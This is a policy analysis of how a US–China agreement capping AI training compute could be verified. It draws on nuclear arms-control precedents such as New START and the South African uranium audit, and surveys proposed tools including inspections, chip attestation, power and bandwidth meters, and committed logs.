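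A signed declaration also makes it clear who lied. The IAEA could find North Korea in non-compliance, and the OPCW could suspend Syria's rights, because each government had formally submitted its own account. But identifying the liar does not guarantee a serious penalty. In June 1994 the IAEA's board suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid to North Korea, a trivial loss compared with enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea responded by leaving the agency, while the United States struggled to win support for UN sanctions.

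Regular exchanges can also build habits and institutions that governments later use for other purposes. War on the Rocks traces how the hotline of 1963 led to permanent risk-reduction centres in Washington and Moscow in 1987. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' role to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The analysis adds that once states know what to expect from each other, a departure from the pattern can be an early warning. For example, rivals would have reason to investigate if a government that had reported its chip count every quarter suddenly stopped.

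Baker goes further and argues that weak verification systems help bring about strong ones. He finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones. The IAEA's inspections, for example, covered only research reactors before they expanded to all of a country's nuclear facilities. He therefore recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system whose gaps states can close quickly when they have the political will.

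His examples are strong systems that began weak, so they don't show that weak systems usually become strong. The biological weapons reports have existed for almost 40 years without leading to inspections. Governments expanded nuclear inspectors' powers after Iraq's hidden programme shocked them, and stronger verification of an AI agreement might also come only after a scandal.

Weak declarations can also do harm if governments read too much into them. For years, the inspections at Tuwaitha did not reveal what Iraq was doing elsewhere. A government that received tidy quarterly reports on a rival's declared data centres could make the same mistake and spend less on looking for undeclared ones. It should treat those reports as claims to investigate, and continue its satellite and intelligence work as if it had never received them.

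## Arms-control declarations backed by inspection

The treaties that first limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, in the 1970s, had no inspections. Each side counted the other's missiles with its own satellites, radars and other intelligence sources, known as national technical means. Three later treaties added detailed declarations and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases to check the declarations. The INF Treaty, in force from 1988, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited long-range nuclear weapons.

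Satellite images can show missile silos, but not how many warheads a missile carries or what a factory is assembling indoors. The treaties therefore combined several kinds of evidence. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, with their numbers, types, locations and dimensions. Under New START, each side updated its list every six months and sent notifications of changes in between. Serial numbers helped inspectors notice if one missile had been swapped for another. The two sides also promised not to jam each other's satellites or hide mobile missiles under nets, and had to open the roofs over certain weapons so that satellites could photograph them.

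START covered the radio signals that a missile sends during a test flight, because they help show how many warheads it can release. According to Baker, a state could encrypt or otherwise conceal these signals only 11 times a year.

He also explains why the lists were so detailed. If Russia declared only a national total, the United States would need to know about many bases to disprove it. If Russia declares a number for every base, a visit to one of them may be enough.

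### One missile from declaration to inspection

Suppose Russia puts a new long-range missile into a silo while New START is in force.

1. Russia notifies the United States that the missile, identified by its serial number, is now deployed at a named base.
2. The next half-yearly update counts the missile in the national total and its warheads in the total for that base.
3. American inspectors arrive at short notice. Before they choose a missile, their hosts declare how many warheads are on each deployed missile at the base.
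4. The inspectors pick one missile. Their hosts open its front section, and the inspectors count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads back through the atmosphere.
5. The inspectors compare their count with the number declared for that missile.

The hosts may cover each cone, so the inspectors learn the number of warheads but not their design. The declaration in step 3 works like a cryptographic commitment because the hosts must fix their figures before they know which missile the inspectors will choose.

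The United States could open at most ten missiles a year in this way. If a tenth of Russia's missiles carried more warheads than declared, opening ten at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9^10). If one in a hundred did, the chance would be 10%. These inspections, like spot checks on a training record, are much better at exposing widespread cheating than a few false entries.

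START had used a rougher method. It assigned each launcher a set number of warheads, so counting launchers gave an upper limit on warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A verifier could treat AI chips the same way and assume that all the chips in a data centre train a single model at peak speed all year. For the data centre with 100,000 chips, that gives 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 32 times the cap of 10^26. Almost every large data centre would appear to break the cap, so the verifier has to find out what the chips did.

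### Inspection quotas and factory gates

The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, and then 10 until the inspections ended in 2001. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. START allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, of four types, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

New START reduced the quota to 18 inspections a year, with ten "Type One" inspections at bases with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" inspections elsewhere. A Type One inspection combined two kinds of START visit, and Russia had fewer sites left to inspect. Each country used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, the US government reported in *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

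By February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged 25,449 notifications, about six a day. The treaty allowed them a combined 36 inspections a year, so they had used nearly all of their quota until the pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020.

At three missile plants, up to 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and watched the plant around the clock, under an arrangement called perimeter portal continuous monitoring. One plant, at Votkinsk in Russia, had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned. It went on to make the SS-25, which was permitted but had a similar-looking first stage.

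The monitors stayed outside the plant. A fence with sensors or cameras ensured that anything large enough to contain a banned missile left through a few gates. There the monitors looked at outgoing loads, measured or weighed them and, if necessary, X-rayed them.

A network tap on a data centre works on the same principle, letting the verifier check what crosses the boundary without going inside. The missile monitors had an easier job because they could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, whereas a forbidden question to an AI model may be no longer than a page of text. Chips are also small, so monitors at a chip factory would have to search bags as well as lorries.

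### After New START

Russia refused to let New START inspections resume in 2022 and stopped sending data and notifications in February 2023. The United States then withheld its own. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says the United States could not certify that Russia had complied with the treaty in 2024. The United States had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for part of the year.

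That assessment shows that without inspections and data exchanges, the United States could still use satellites and other intelligence to rule out a large violation, but not a small one. Even with inspections, according to the report, some uncertainty about the number of warheads would have remained. The report also argues that the risk of being caught during an inspection can deter a state from making false declarations.

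New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits and the right to inspect. The United States and Russia still have their own satellites and the risk-reduction centres through which they exchange messages. They also have agreements from 1988 and 1989 on notifying each other of missile launches and major exercises. The US State Department (2023) said it was continuing to send notices under these agreements after Russia stopped its New START notifications. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* confirms that both countries still carry out a range of such measures.

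American and Russian negotiators agreed in February that they needed new talks soon, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that the talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but agreed to no limits or inspections.

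### Fifteen years of plant records in South Africa

A missile inspector compares a declaration with what is at the base on the day of the visit, whereas an AI verifier would often need to check what chips did months or years earlier. The closest precedent for checking past activity in this way is an audit in South Africa.

In 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its nuclear material, including several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. The IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared everything it had made.

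The uranium came from a pilot plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, which had produced it between January 1978 and November 1989. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors examined the plant's accounts, its operating logs, the registers of uranium going in and out, and its electricity consumption since 1980. They made random checks across all the records and closely studied the periods when production had fluctuated. They also analysed many samples of the uranium.

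The most important calculation concerned uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant does not create any uranium-235. It only concentrates what is already there, so the amounts have to balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses.

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains about 7.1 kg of uranium-235. If the plant produces 5 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, the product contains 4.5 kg of uranium-235. Ignoring losses, the other 2.6 kg should be in the 995 kg of waste, at a concentration of 0.26%. But if the operator measured that concentration only to within 0.05 percentage points, the material balance could be wrong by 0.5 kg, a ninth of the uranium-235 in the product, and someone could remove that much without causing a discrepancy larger than the measurement error.

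South Africa's records had this weakness. The plant's managers saw little financial value in the waste and had no formal programme for measuring it. The inspectors' first calculation did not balance. Members of the team returned four times and examined thousands of records, including technical reports on chemical losses in the plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) says this work substantially reduced the discrepancy. In September 1993, almost two years after the declaration, the agency judged that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

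In an interview recorded by PNNL, one inspector recalls estimating the plant's output before he knew the declared figure, so that the declaration could not influence his estimate. An AI verifier could do the same by having one team estimate a data centre's chip-hours from its electricity and maintenance records before seeing the operator's total.

The audit was possible only because South Africa had kept more records than it had to. The IAEA's agreements require operators to keep records for five years, but many of the plant's records went back to the mid-1970s. The American AI laws also require developers to keep the unredacted versions of their reports for five years. An agreement that relies on auditing old logs should require operators to keep them for as long as the verifier might want to examine them.

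Even with all these records, the inspectors did not at first know that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. It had completed six, then dismantled them and melted down their uranium. It returned the uranium to the civilian nuclear authority by 6 September 1991, ten days before its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme only in March 1993. By then the government had destroyed most of the classified documents about it.

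Before that announcement, inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, and found no evidence of nuclear tests. South Africa had not tested there, but it had dug two test shafts in the 1970s. The inspectors did not know this history, but the uranium declaration could still be complete because the uranium from the weapons was back in the declared stock. Similarly, a verifier could account for every chip-hour at a data centre and still not know what the chips had computed.

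South Africa wanted the inspectors to believe its declaration and let them visit every place they asked to see, though it withheld shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers. A less cooperative state could have refused access. It could also have rewritten its records before the inspectors arrived, since nobody outside held copies or hashes of them, but it would have had to make fifteen years of electricity, maintenance and uranium records agree with each other and with the samples.

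### A declaration that opens in steps

A complete declaration can endanger the state that makes it. If North Korea listed all its nuclear sites and the negotiations then collapsed, the United States would have a list of targets. To avoid this, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that a state commit to its full list at the start but reveal it one site at a time.

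The state first divides its map into a grid. For North Korea, the proposal uses a rectangle of 7 degrees of longitude by 6 degrees of latitude. With one point for every minute of arc, or roughly every mile, the grid has

7 × 6 × 60 × 60 = 151,200 points.

Every point has a fixed position in a Merkle tree. If the state has a nuclear site there, the entry gives the site's type and status and commits to further details, such as the number of warheads. If there is no site, the entry commits to that fact. Because each entry includes a random number, outsiders cannot tell from the hashes which points are empty. North Korea might have to declare 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the points would be empty.

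The state publishes only the root of the tree. To open one entry, it reveals the contents and 18 other hashes.

Before an inspection, the state would open the entry for one site, and the inspectors would check whether it was correct. The state could wait to reveal the number of warheads until both sides were ready. Each entry would include a random number from the inspectors, to prove that the state wrote the entry after receiving the number. Each side could choose a hash function it trusted, and they could combine the two so that the commitment would stay secure even if only one was sound.

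The tree also lets the other side look for undeclared sites. Suppose the United States sees a suspicious building in a satellite image. It sends the coordinates to North Korea, which opens the entry for that point. If the entry lists a site, the two sides can arrange to inspect it later. If the entry is empty, inspectors visit to make sure nothing forbidden is there. An agreement would have to limit such questions, since a verifier that could ask about every point would soon have the whole list.

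The commitment does not prevent North Korea from leaving out a secret site. North Korea can enter "nothing" for that location and hope the United States never asks about it. Inspection makes this risky only if the United States has some reason to suspect the location.

No state is known to have used this escrow. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had already explored the idea because most states were reluctant to declare their warheads. Newer versions are also only proposals. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, suggest a "Warhead Passport" that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads. In UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), a state without a treaty partner would voluntarily limit its silo-based missiles, and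 random numbers from a public source would determine which silos it must show to satellites as empty.

Governments could use the same method for data centres. Each would commit to a list of its sites and the number of chips at each, then open the entries as trust grew. But a slow schedule would suit training runs much less well than missiles, which stay in service for decades. If a state with 50 data centres opened one entry a month, the last would stay hidden for about four years, while the example site needs only 29 days to reach the compute cap.

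### The regimes compared

| | Missile treaties (New START) | South African audit | Cryptographic escrow (proposed) | AI developers' reports today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | Each state, about its own weapons | The plant's operator, for its own use | The state | The company |
| Check on integrity | The other state keeps its copy of every exchange | Inspectors compare separate sets of records | Anyone can compare an opened entry with the published root | Regulators keep what companies file; no routine check on internal records |
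| Check on correctness | Inspectors count the warheads on up to ten missiles a year | Inspectors recalculate output and analyse samples | Inspectors visit each site once the state has revealed it | Mostly none; Illinois requires audits from 2028, but not of compute |
| Check on completeness | Satellites, notifications, serial numbers | Uranium balance, visits and intelligence | Questions about suspicious places, followed by inspection | No routine check |
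| Access | 18 inspections a year | Every place the team asked to visit | One site at a time | Mainly documents |
| Time to detection | 65% chance within a year if a tenth of missiles carry extra warheads | Almost two years to check 15 years of production | Unknown, because no state has used it | Unknown |

### Are chips like missiles?

Baker's 2023 study compares nuclear verification with a system that would check large training runs through mechanisms built into AI chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that states have already managed for nuclear weapons. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as the IAEA's inspections,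 or less.

He also finds no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying missile limits, nuclear non-proliferation and test bans. This is encouraging, although a violation nobody discovered would not appear in the record. The INF Treaty shows that a good verification system may not save an agreement. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied the violation, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

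Counting chips is a reasonable parallel to counting missiles. Inspectors could record the chips' serial numbers, then choose racks at random and compare what they find with the operator's list.

The parallel with arms control no longer holds once the chips are running. Inspectors who find four warheads on a missile declared to carry three have found a false declaration, but they cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can compare with objective standards, while nobody has a similar way to detect an AI system's harmful effects before they happen.

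This objection is most serious for rules about what a model can do. It is less serious for a compute cap, which limits a quantity that a verifier can measure, at least in principle. Baker would measure it with mechanisms on the chips. The missile treaties are a precedent for counting chips, but until those mechanisms are ready, verifiers will need recomputation or network taps to learn what the chips did.

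Small errors in a declaration would also matter more for AI. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so a 1% error would be seven, which would hardly change the balance of power. But 1% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips is 202,000, enough for two data centres like the one in the example. Checking a random sample of chips would be affordable, but even a very small undetected fraction could be dangerous.

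Violations of an AI agreement can also happen much faster. A state needs years to develop and deploy a new missile, so an update every six months is useful. In six months, the example site could complete six training runs that each reached the compute cap.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to deal with equipment that has both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can make bomb material if its operator rearranges the centrifuges, so inspectors have to check what the plant produces and cannot rely on counting centrifuges. Uranium leaves physical traces, but inspectors could not rerun South Africa's enrichment plant as it was in 1983, the way an AI verifier can rerun part of an old computation.

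All these methods depend on the inspected party's continued consent. The United States had the right to 18 inspections a year under New START but could not carry them out once Russia refused. Baker thought in 2023 that states would accept less costly and intrusive verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they considered AI security a lower priority. He thought this difference might shrink if the risks became more pressing.

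An agreement between the United States and China would face another difficulty. American and Soviet inspectors developed their procedures over decades, while China has hardly any nuclear risk-reduction agreements with the United States. China also refuses to negotiate nuclear limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. It could object to a limit on AI computing for the same reason, since it has far fewer advanced chips than the United States.

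Researchers from China and Western countries have begun to examine the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses combining human oversight, technical proofs and checks on computing infrastructure, but cautions that these methods are at different stages of development. China has already shown some willingness to give notice without a treaty. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, it told the United States and other countries in advance about its missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Advance notice of a large training run would be a similar step and would not require either country to admit inspectors.

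## Human inspectors and hardware mechanisms as the next steps

Admitting inspectors would be a much bigger step than giving notice of a training run, but it needs little new equipment. Hardware mechanisms are functions in or attached to AI chips that measure how the chips are used, produce signed evidence of that use (attestation), or restrict it. They could give a verifier more information about the computations themselves, but most still need years of work.

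### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", which goes much further than a visit to a missile base. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and examine the hardware. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and data on computing use. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records.

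This access would add context to a record. If a data centre's log lists two training jobs under different project names, an inspector could read the messages in which engineers planned them and ask whether both belong to the same model. Inspectors could also check compliance with rules that cannot be expressed as a FLOP count, such as limits on how long AI agents may do research without supervision, or on post-training, the further training that improves a finished model at tasks such as coding.

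Inspectors can't read everything, so AI Frontiers suggests they start with the jobs that use the most computing power. The example site provides 876 million chip-hours a year, so if inspectors examined every job of 100,000 chip-hours or more, they would examine at most 24 a day. To avoid inspection, the operator would have to split a forbidden run of 69 million chip-hours into about 700 smaller jobs, each starting from the model the previous one saved, and a committed log of saved states would link those jobs.

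AI Frontiers claims that all this requires no new technology. But Trump's adviser David Sacks says of any agreement with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Inspectors with this much access could verify a good deal, so Sacks's claim is too sweeping. But AI Frontiers makes their job sound easier than it is. The company writes the logs and runs the systems that display them, so a state could prepare a clean set of code and job records to show them. Published hashes would make this harder, because inspectors could check that the log on the screen produces the root that outside witnesses signed. They could also pick a rack of chips at random, ask what it is running and have the operator save the model's state while they watch.

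Large projects are hard to hide from inspectors who talk to the staff every day. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding those at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But they expect these numbers to fall as AI systems do more of the work, which would leave inspectors fewer people to question.

### Secrets and hidden sites

The most obvious objection to human inspectors is that they would learn trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that a rival state could already steal most of what inspectors would learn, since employees change companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies can bribe them or break into their computers.

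This reply partly undermines the case for inspection, because if secrets leaked that easily, each government would already know much of what the other's laboratories were doing. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying can reliably reveal that much. Inspectors would get the information legally, but a government that suspects some of its secrets are being stolen may still refuse to let inspectors see many more.

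Secrets are hardest to protect where permitted and forbidden work share a building. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* contrasts missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with a fermenter that may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a plant full of unrelated commercial processes. An AI laboratory is more like the fermenter.

Narrower inspections would reveal less. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to agreed questions and restricting how much information auditors receive, if necessary to a single yes or no. A national verification office could also hire citizens of third countries as interviewers. Limits on questions and information would make it harder for inspectors to follow up a suspicion.

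Another objection is that a state could move forbidden work to a site with no inspectors. AI Frontiers replies that a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so auditors could compare production and sales records with declared computing power, then check further against satellite images and electricity data. This is a good answer for chips made after an agreement but a weaker one for existing chips, about a million of which may have no traceable owner.

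If a country refuses access, AI Frontiers suggests that its rival could still slow it down through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These coercive acts might start the conflict that an agreement was meant to prevent.

According to AI Frontiers, the remaining obstacle is political will. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before technical ones do. Governments could start with domestic inspectors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories with the same access as employees. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public services, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role during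 development. Domestic evaluators would not reassure a rival government, but their work would show which records inspectors need and how much secret information they see.

### Confidential computing

Suppose a Chinese verifier wants to test whether an American model knows how to make a biological weapon. The developer won't hand over the model, and the verifier won't reveal its questions. Confidential computing would let them run the test in three steps:

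1. Both sides read and approve the test program.
2. Each encrypts its input so that only this program, running on a particular chip, can decrypt it.
3. The chip runs the program and signs the result with a secret key stored inside it.

The signature attests that the approved program produced this result from these inputs. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used the method for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. The result does not show whether the company uses the same model elsewhere or what its chips do at other times.

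As with secure enclaves, an inspected party that owns the building can attack the hardware this method relies on. If it extracts the secret key, it can sign false results. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security features, counting both its own and those of its competitor AMD.

### Signed workload certificates

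A workload certificate is a chip's signed statement of which code and data a job used, which model it started with and what it produced. Baker and colleagues outline a system based on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. When loading a job, the operator declares whether it is training or serving and where in memory the model and data will be. The approved software compares this declaration with what the code does and signs the certificate.

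The operator could throw away the certificate for a forbidden job. Each chip could therefore keep a counter that only goes up. If the counter stands at 1,240 and the operator hands over 1,239 certificates, one is missing.

A limited version of such certificates exists as open-source software. It is harder to recognise model weights that an operator has disguised as ordinary data. An operator could also connect chips that issue no certificates, so the certified chips would have to check that their neighbours run the approved software too.

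On chips that already have secure boot, a software update might prevent the operator from disabling secure boot, but it can't repair flaws in the silicon. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Power and bandwidth meters

Engineers could attach meters to existing equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting devices that measure each chip's energy use and the pattern of communication between chips, then send signed readings to a verifier. The devices cannot show what is happening inside the computation.

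Bandwidth, the amount of data sent per second, is useful because large training runs need so much of it. Suppose the example site trains its model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 200 groups of 500 chips. The groups have to share their updates to the model. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of updates is 800 gigabytes. If the site processes 16 million tokens between updates, it needs one about every second:

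6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^7 ÷ (4 × 10^19) ≈ 1 second.

Each group therefore sends about 800 gigabytes per second. When the same group serves customers, it sends only about one megabyte of text per second.

A dishonest operator could shrink this difference. If it shared updates only once every 500 rounds and compressed them to a quarter of their size, each group would send 400 megabytes per second, though this might make the model somewhat worse. A group might send 100 megabytes per second anyway if files and control messages brought total traffic to 100 times the customer text, so the difference would be only fourfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report lists progress in distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification.

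A strict bandwidth limit between groups would still support a compute cap well, because a single group of 500 chips would need about 16 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The limit would be less useful for a ban on all training at a site, since one group could train a small model or modify an existing one without sending updates to the others.

Power readings are harder to interpret, so verifiers would first need to measure some known jobs. Baker and colleagues would look for chips that use more power or time than a declared job should need. They think keeping errors small might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

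### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would place a second, more secure processor next to the AI chip, with a tamper-resistant casing. This processor would examine data entering and leaving the chip, and could block a forbidden job as well as report it. The guarantees are flexible because the parties could agree on new rules after installation. MIRI notes that the second processor may be easier to secure because it has less work to do than the AI chip.

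Baker and colleagues think the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chip, because connections inside a server are often proprietary and carry about a terabyte per second. Devices between servers would be easier to add but would monitor less of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* mentions another proposal, for a small extra chip that monitors traffic between an AI chip and its memory.

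A FlexHEG could also stop an AI chip from working at full speed unless it regularly received a signed licence. Hidden chips at undeclared sites would then become nearly useless when their licences ran out. But whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. Alternatively, the inspected state could issue its own licences from a few known chips while the verifier watched, so the verifier would see every licence but couldn't refuse one.

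| Mechanism | What it attests to | What it misses | Can it be added to existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | An agreed program gave this result | Everything else the chips do | Already in many recent chips, with doubtful security against states |
| Workload certificates | Code, data and models used in each job | Chips outside the scheme; disguised weights | Partly, where secure boot exists |
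| Power and bandwidth meters | How much energy the chips used and how much data they exchanged | The content of the computation | Yes |
| FlexHEGs | Whether jobs follow the agreed rules | Older chips without the device | Weaker versions, yes; the strongest need redesigned hardware |

### How soon the tools could be ready

| Source | Inspectors and staff | Devices outside the chip | Functions inside the chip |
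|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Advisory Board (2025) | No date | Some retrofits possible; no date | For hardware generally, two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible |
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Comparatively quick | Perhaps several months of focused work | Several years for new functions |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Little preparation | No date; probably possible to evade until research advances | The same, and insecure chips may need replacing |
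| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Inspections feasible | No single date | One to four years for hashing models on the chip |
| MIRI (2026) | Almost immediately | Needs better protection against tampering | Not yet secure against a well-resourced state |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Harack and colleagues' figure of several months covers designing, building and installing a narrow-purpose device. The same report says many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of using such devices at scale. They judge that rules for data-centre computations cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons, which is discouraging for the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

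The optimistic end of the UN range also assumed money that may not have arrived. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Together, those grants fall short of the "tens of millions" assumed. Seventeen months after the UN brief, the pilots described earlier are still at an early stage. A government should therefore expect inspectors to be available first and not count on having secure hardware within two years.

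Some checks on exported chips could come sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to verify where controlled chips are, who uses them and what for. They consider all of these methods possible within about a year, and regulators, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. The methods could also help monitor an international agreement, though China would have little reason to accept a system built only to enforce American export controls.

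The US–Chinese paper by Shih and colleagues treats its three approaches as complementary. Inspectors fit most naturally under oversight-based verification, cryptographic proofs under proof-based verification, and meters and secure chips under infrastructure-based verification. The paper recommends further research and testing that both countries can trust, and discussions involving governments and companies. This much agreement between researchers from both countries is useful, but it does not commit either government.

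### Which records to commit now

Developers can start preserving evidence before inspectors or hardware are ready. Cankaya separates capturing and committing evidence from evaluating it, which means that a verifier could build the computers for an audit years after the operator made the records. For later tests to work, the operator would need to keep at least:

- for each job, its start and end times, the chips' serial numbers, and hashes of the starting and final models;
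- for training, the saved states, data order, code, random seeds, software versions and division of work among chips;
- for serving, a sample of questions and answers with the model's hash and the settings needed to reproduce them;
- for the site, power and network readings, deliveries, repairs and disposals of chips.

All operators should use the same fields, units and definitions. They should hash each field with its own random number, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, and send the root to outside witnesses every day. An operator could then reveal how many chips a job used without revealing the model's size.

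Keeping these records for ten years would be safer than keeping them for five. Harack and colleagues think verification of data-centre rules could take five years to develop, so with a five-year limit the first files would expire just as the tools became available. At an assumed $5 per terabyte per month, storing the 1.9 petabytes of hourly saved states from the 14-day run for ten years would cost about $1.1 million, less than 2% of the $67 million spent on computing. The files would need to be encrypted and kept offline.

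Keeping every customer's questions for ten years would be a serious invasion of privacy. Instead, the operator could commit to each day's traffic and then receive a random number from the witnesses, which would determine the one answer in 1,000 to keep, so the operator could not choose. It would delete the rest after a short period.

Chips also become obsolete, and exact reruns may require the original type. An operator should therefore keep a few of the old chips in working order, or keep software that imitates their rounding.

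Later tools can test whether these records are correct, but they can't fill every gap. A meter installed in 2029 cannot measure a chip's power use in 2026, and a new chip cannot certify a job that ran on an old one. Evidence that an early log is complete would still have to come from chip deliveries, electricity bills and staff.

### What would trigger each stage

Neither the US nor China is fully prepared even for the reporting stage. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing centre has $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has stronger regulatory powers but no central AI safety body, so several ministries share the work.

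With those gaps in mind, the two countries could use the following sequence.

| Stage | What would trigger it | Rules it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Committed records, declarations and notices | Each government requires them of its own companies; no treaty needed | Advance notice of training; incident reports; exchanges of chip counts |
| 2. Inspectors at declared sites | A signed limit, and six months of daily roots without unexplained gaps | A cap of 10^26 FLOP at those sites; limits on unsupervised AI research |
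| 3. Meters, taps and sealed audit rooms | Attackers chosen by both sides fail to defeat a pilot, and false alarms stay below an agreed rate | Lists of approved models; bans on large training runs at a site |
| 4. Secure functions in new chips | Independent teams fail to extract keys, and manufacturers include the functions in all new AI chips | Lower compute limits; stronger controls on undeclared sites |

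Governments should choose the rules before they order verification equipment. Amodo notes that some verification tools can support several rules while others work for only one. It asks companies and governments which claims matter most. If they want a list of approved models, for example, tools for matching answers to models are more urgent than power meters.

The last stage would take a long time to cover most computing power. If the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip had the secure function, seven eighths of the computing power would be covered after three years. But the original 20.2 million chips, enough for about 200 sites like the one in the example, would still exist until they wore out. Inspectors and power checks would therefore still be needed.

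A serious AI incident might make governments willing to skip a stage. They could use that opportunity better if they had already agreed on who may enter a site, what inspectors may copy, and how to handle an alarm.

### Could a weak start do harm?

Like weak declarations, interim tools may give governments a false sense of security. Companies could also cite their logs as a reason to reject inspectors or better hardware.

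The harm depends on how much a government believes the tools can detect. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and then the verifier finds nothing. If the system would have detected cheating half the time, the remaining probability is

0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

If the government wrongly believes that the system detects 95% of cheating, it will put the probability of cheating at only 1.2%. Even the weaker system reduces uncertainty, but overrating it makes the government far too confident. This calculation leaves out false alarms.

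The main argument for starting anyway is that stronger verification needs institutions as well as equipment. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) adds that an incomplete system needs legal powers and precedents for closing its gaps. Early records would also establish baselines, such as how often chips fail without tampering or how much power a normal job uses. Without these records, inspectors would have to collect those figures while responding to suspected violations.

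Those benefits do not guarantee that governments will move to the next stage, as the history of the Biological Weapons Convention shows. An AI agreement could reduce the risk of stalling at the first stage by giving that stage an expiry date, publishing an annual list of the violations it could not detect, and funding test attacks on the next stage's equipment. If a government rejected those terms, its rival would have some reason to doubt that it wants stronger verification.

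There is a stronger case for committing records now than for relying on them. Governments can install a meter late and still use it from then on, but they cannot recover a training log that nobody kept, or prove that an operator did not rewrite a log before publishing its first hash.
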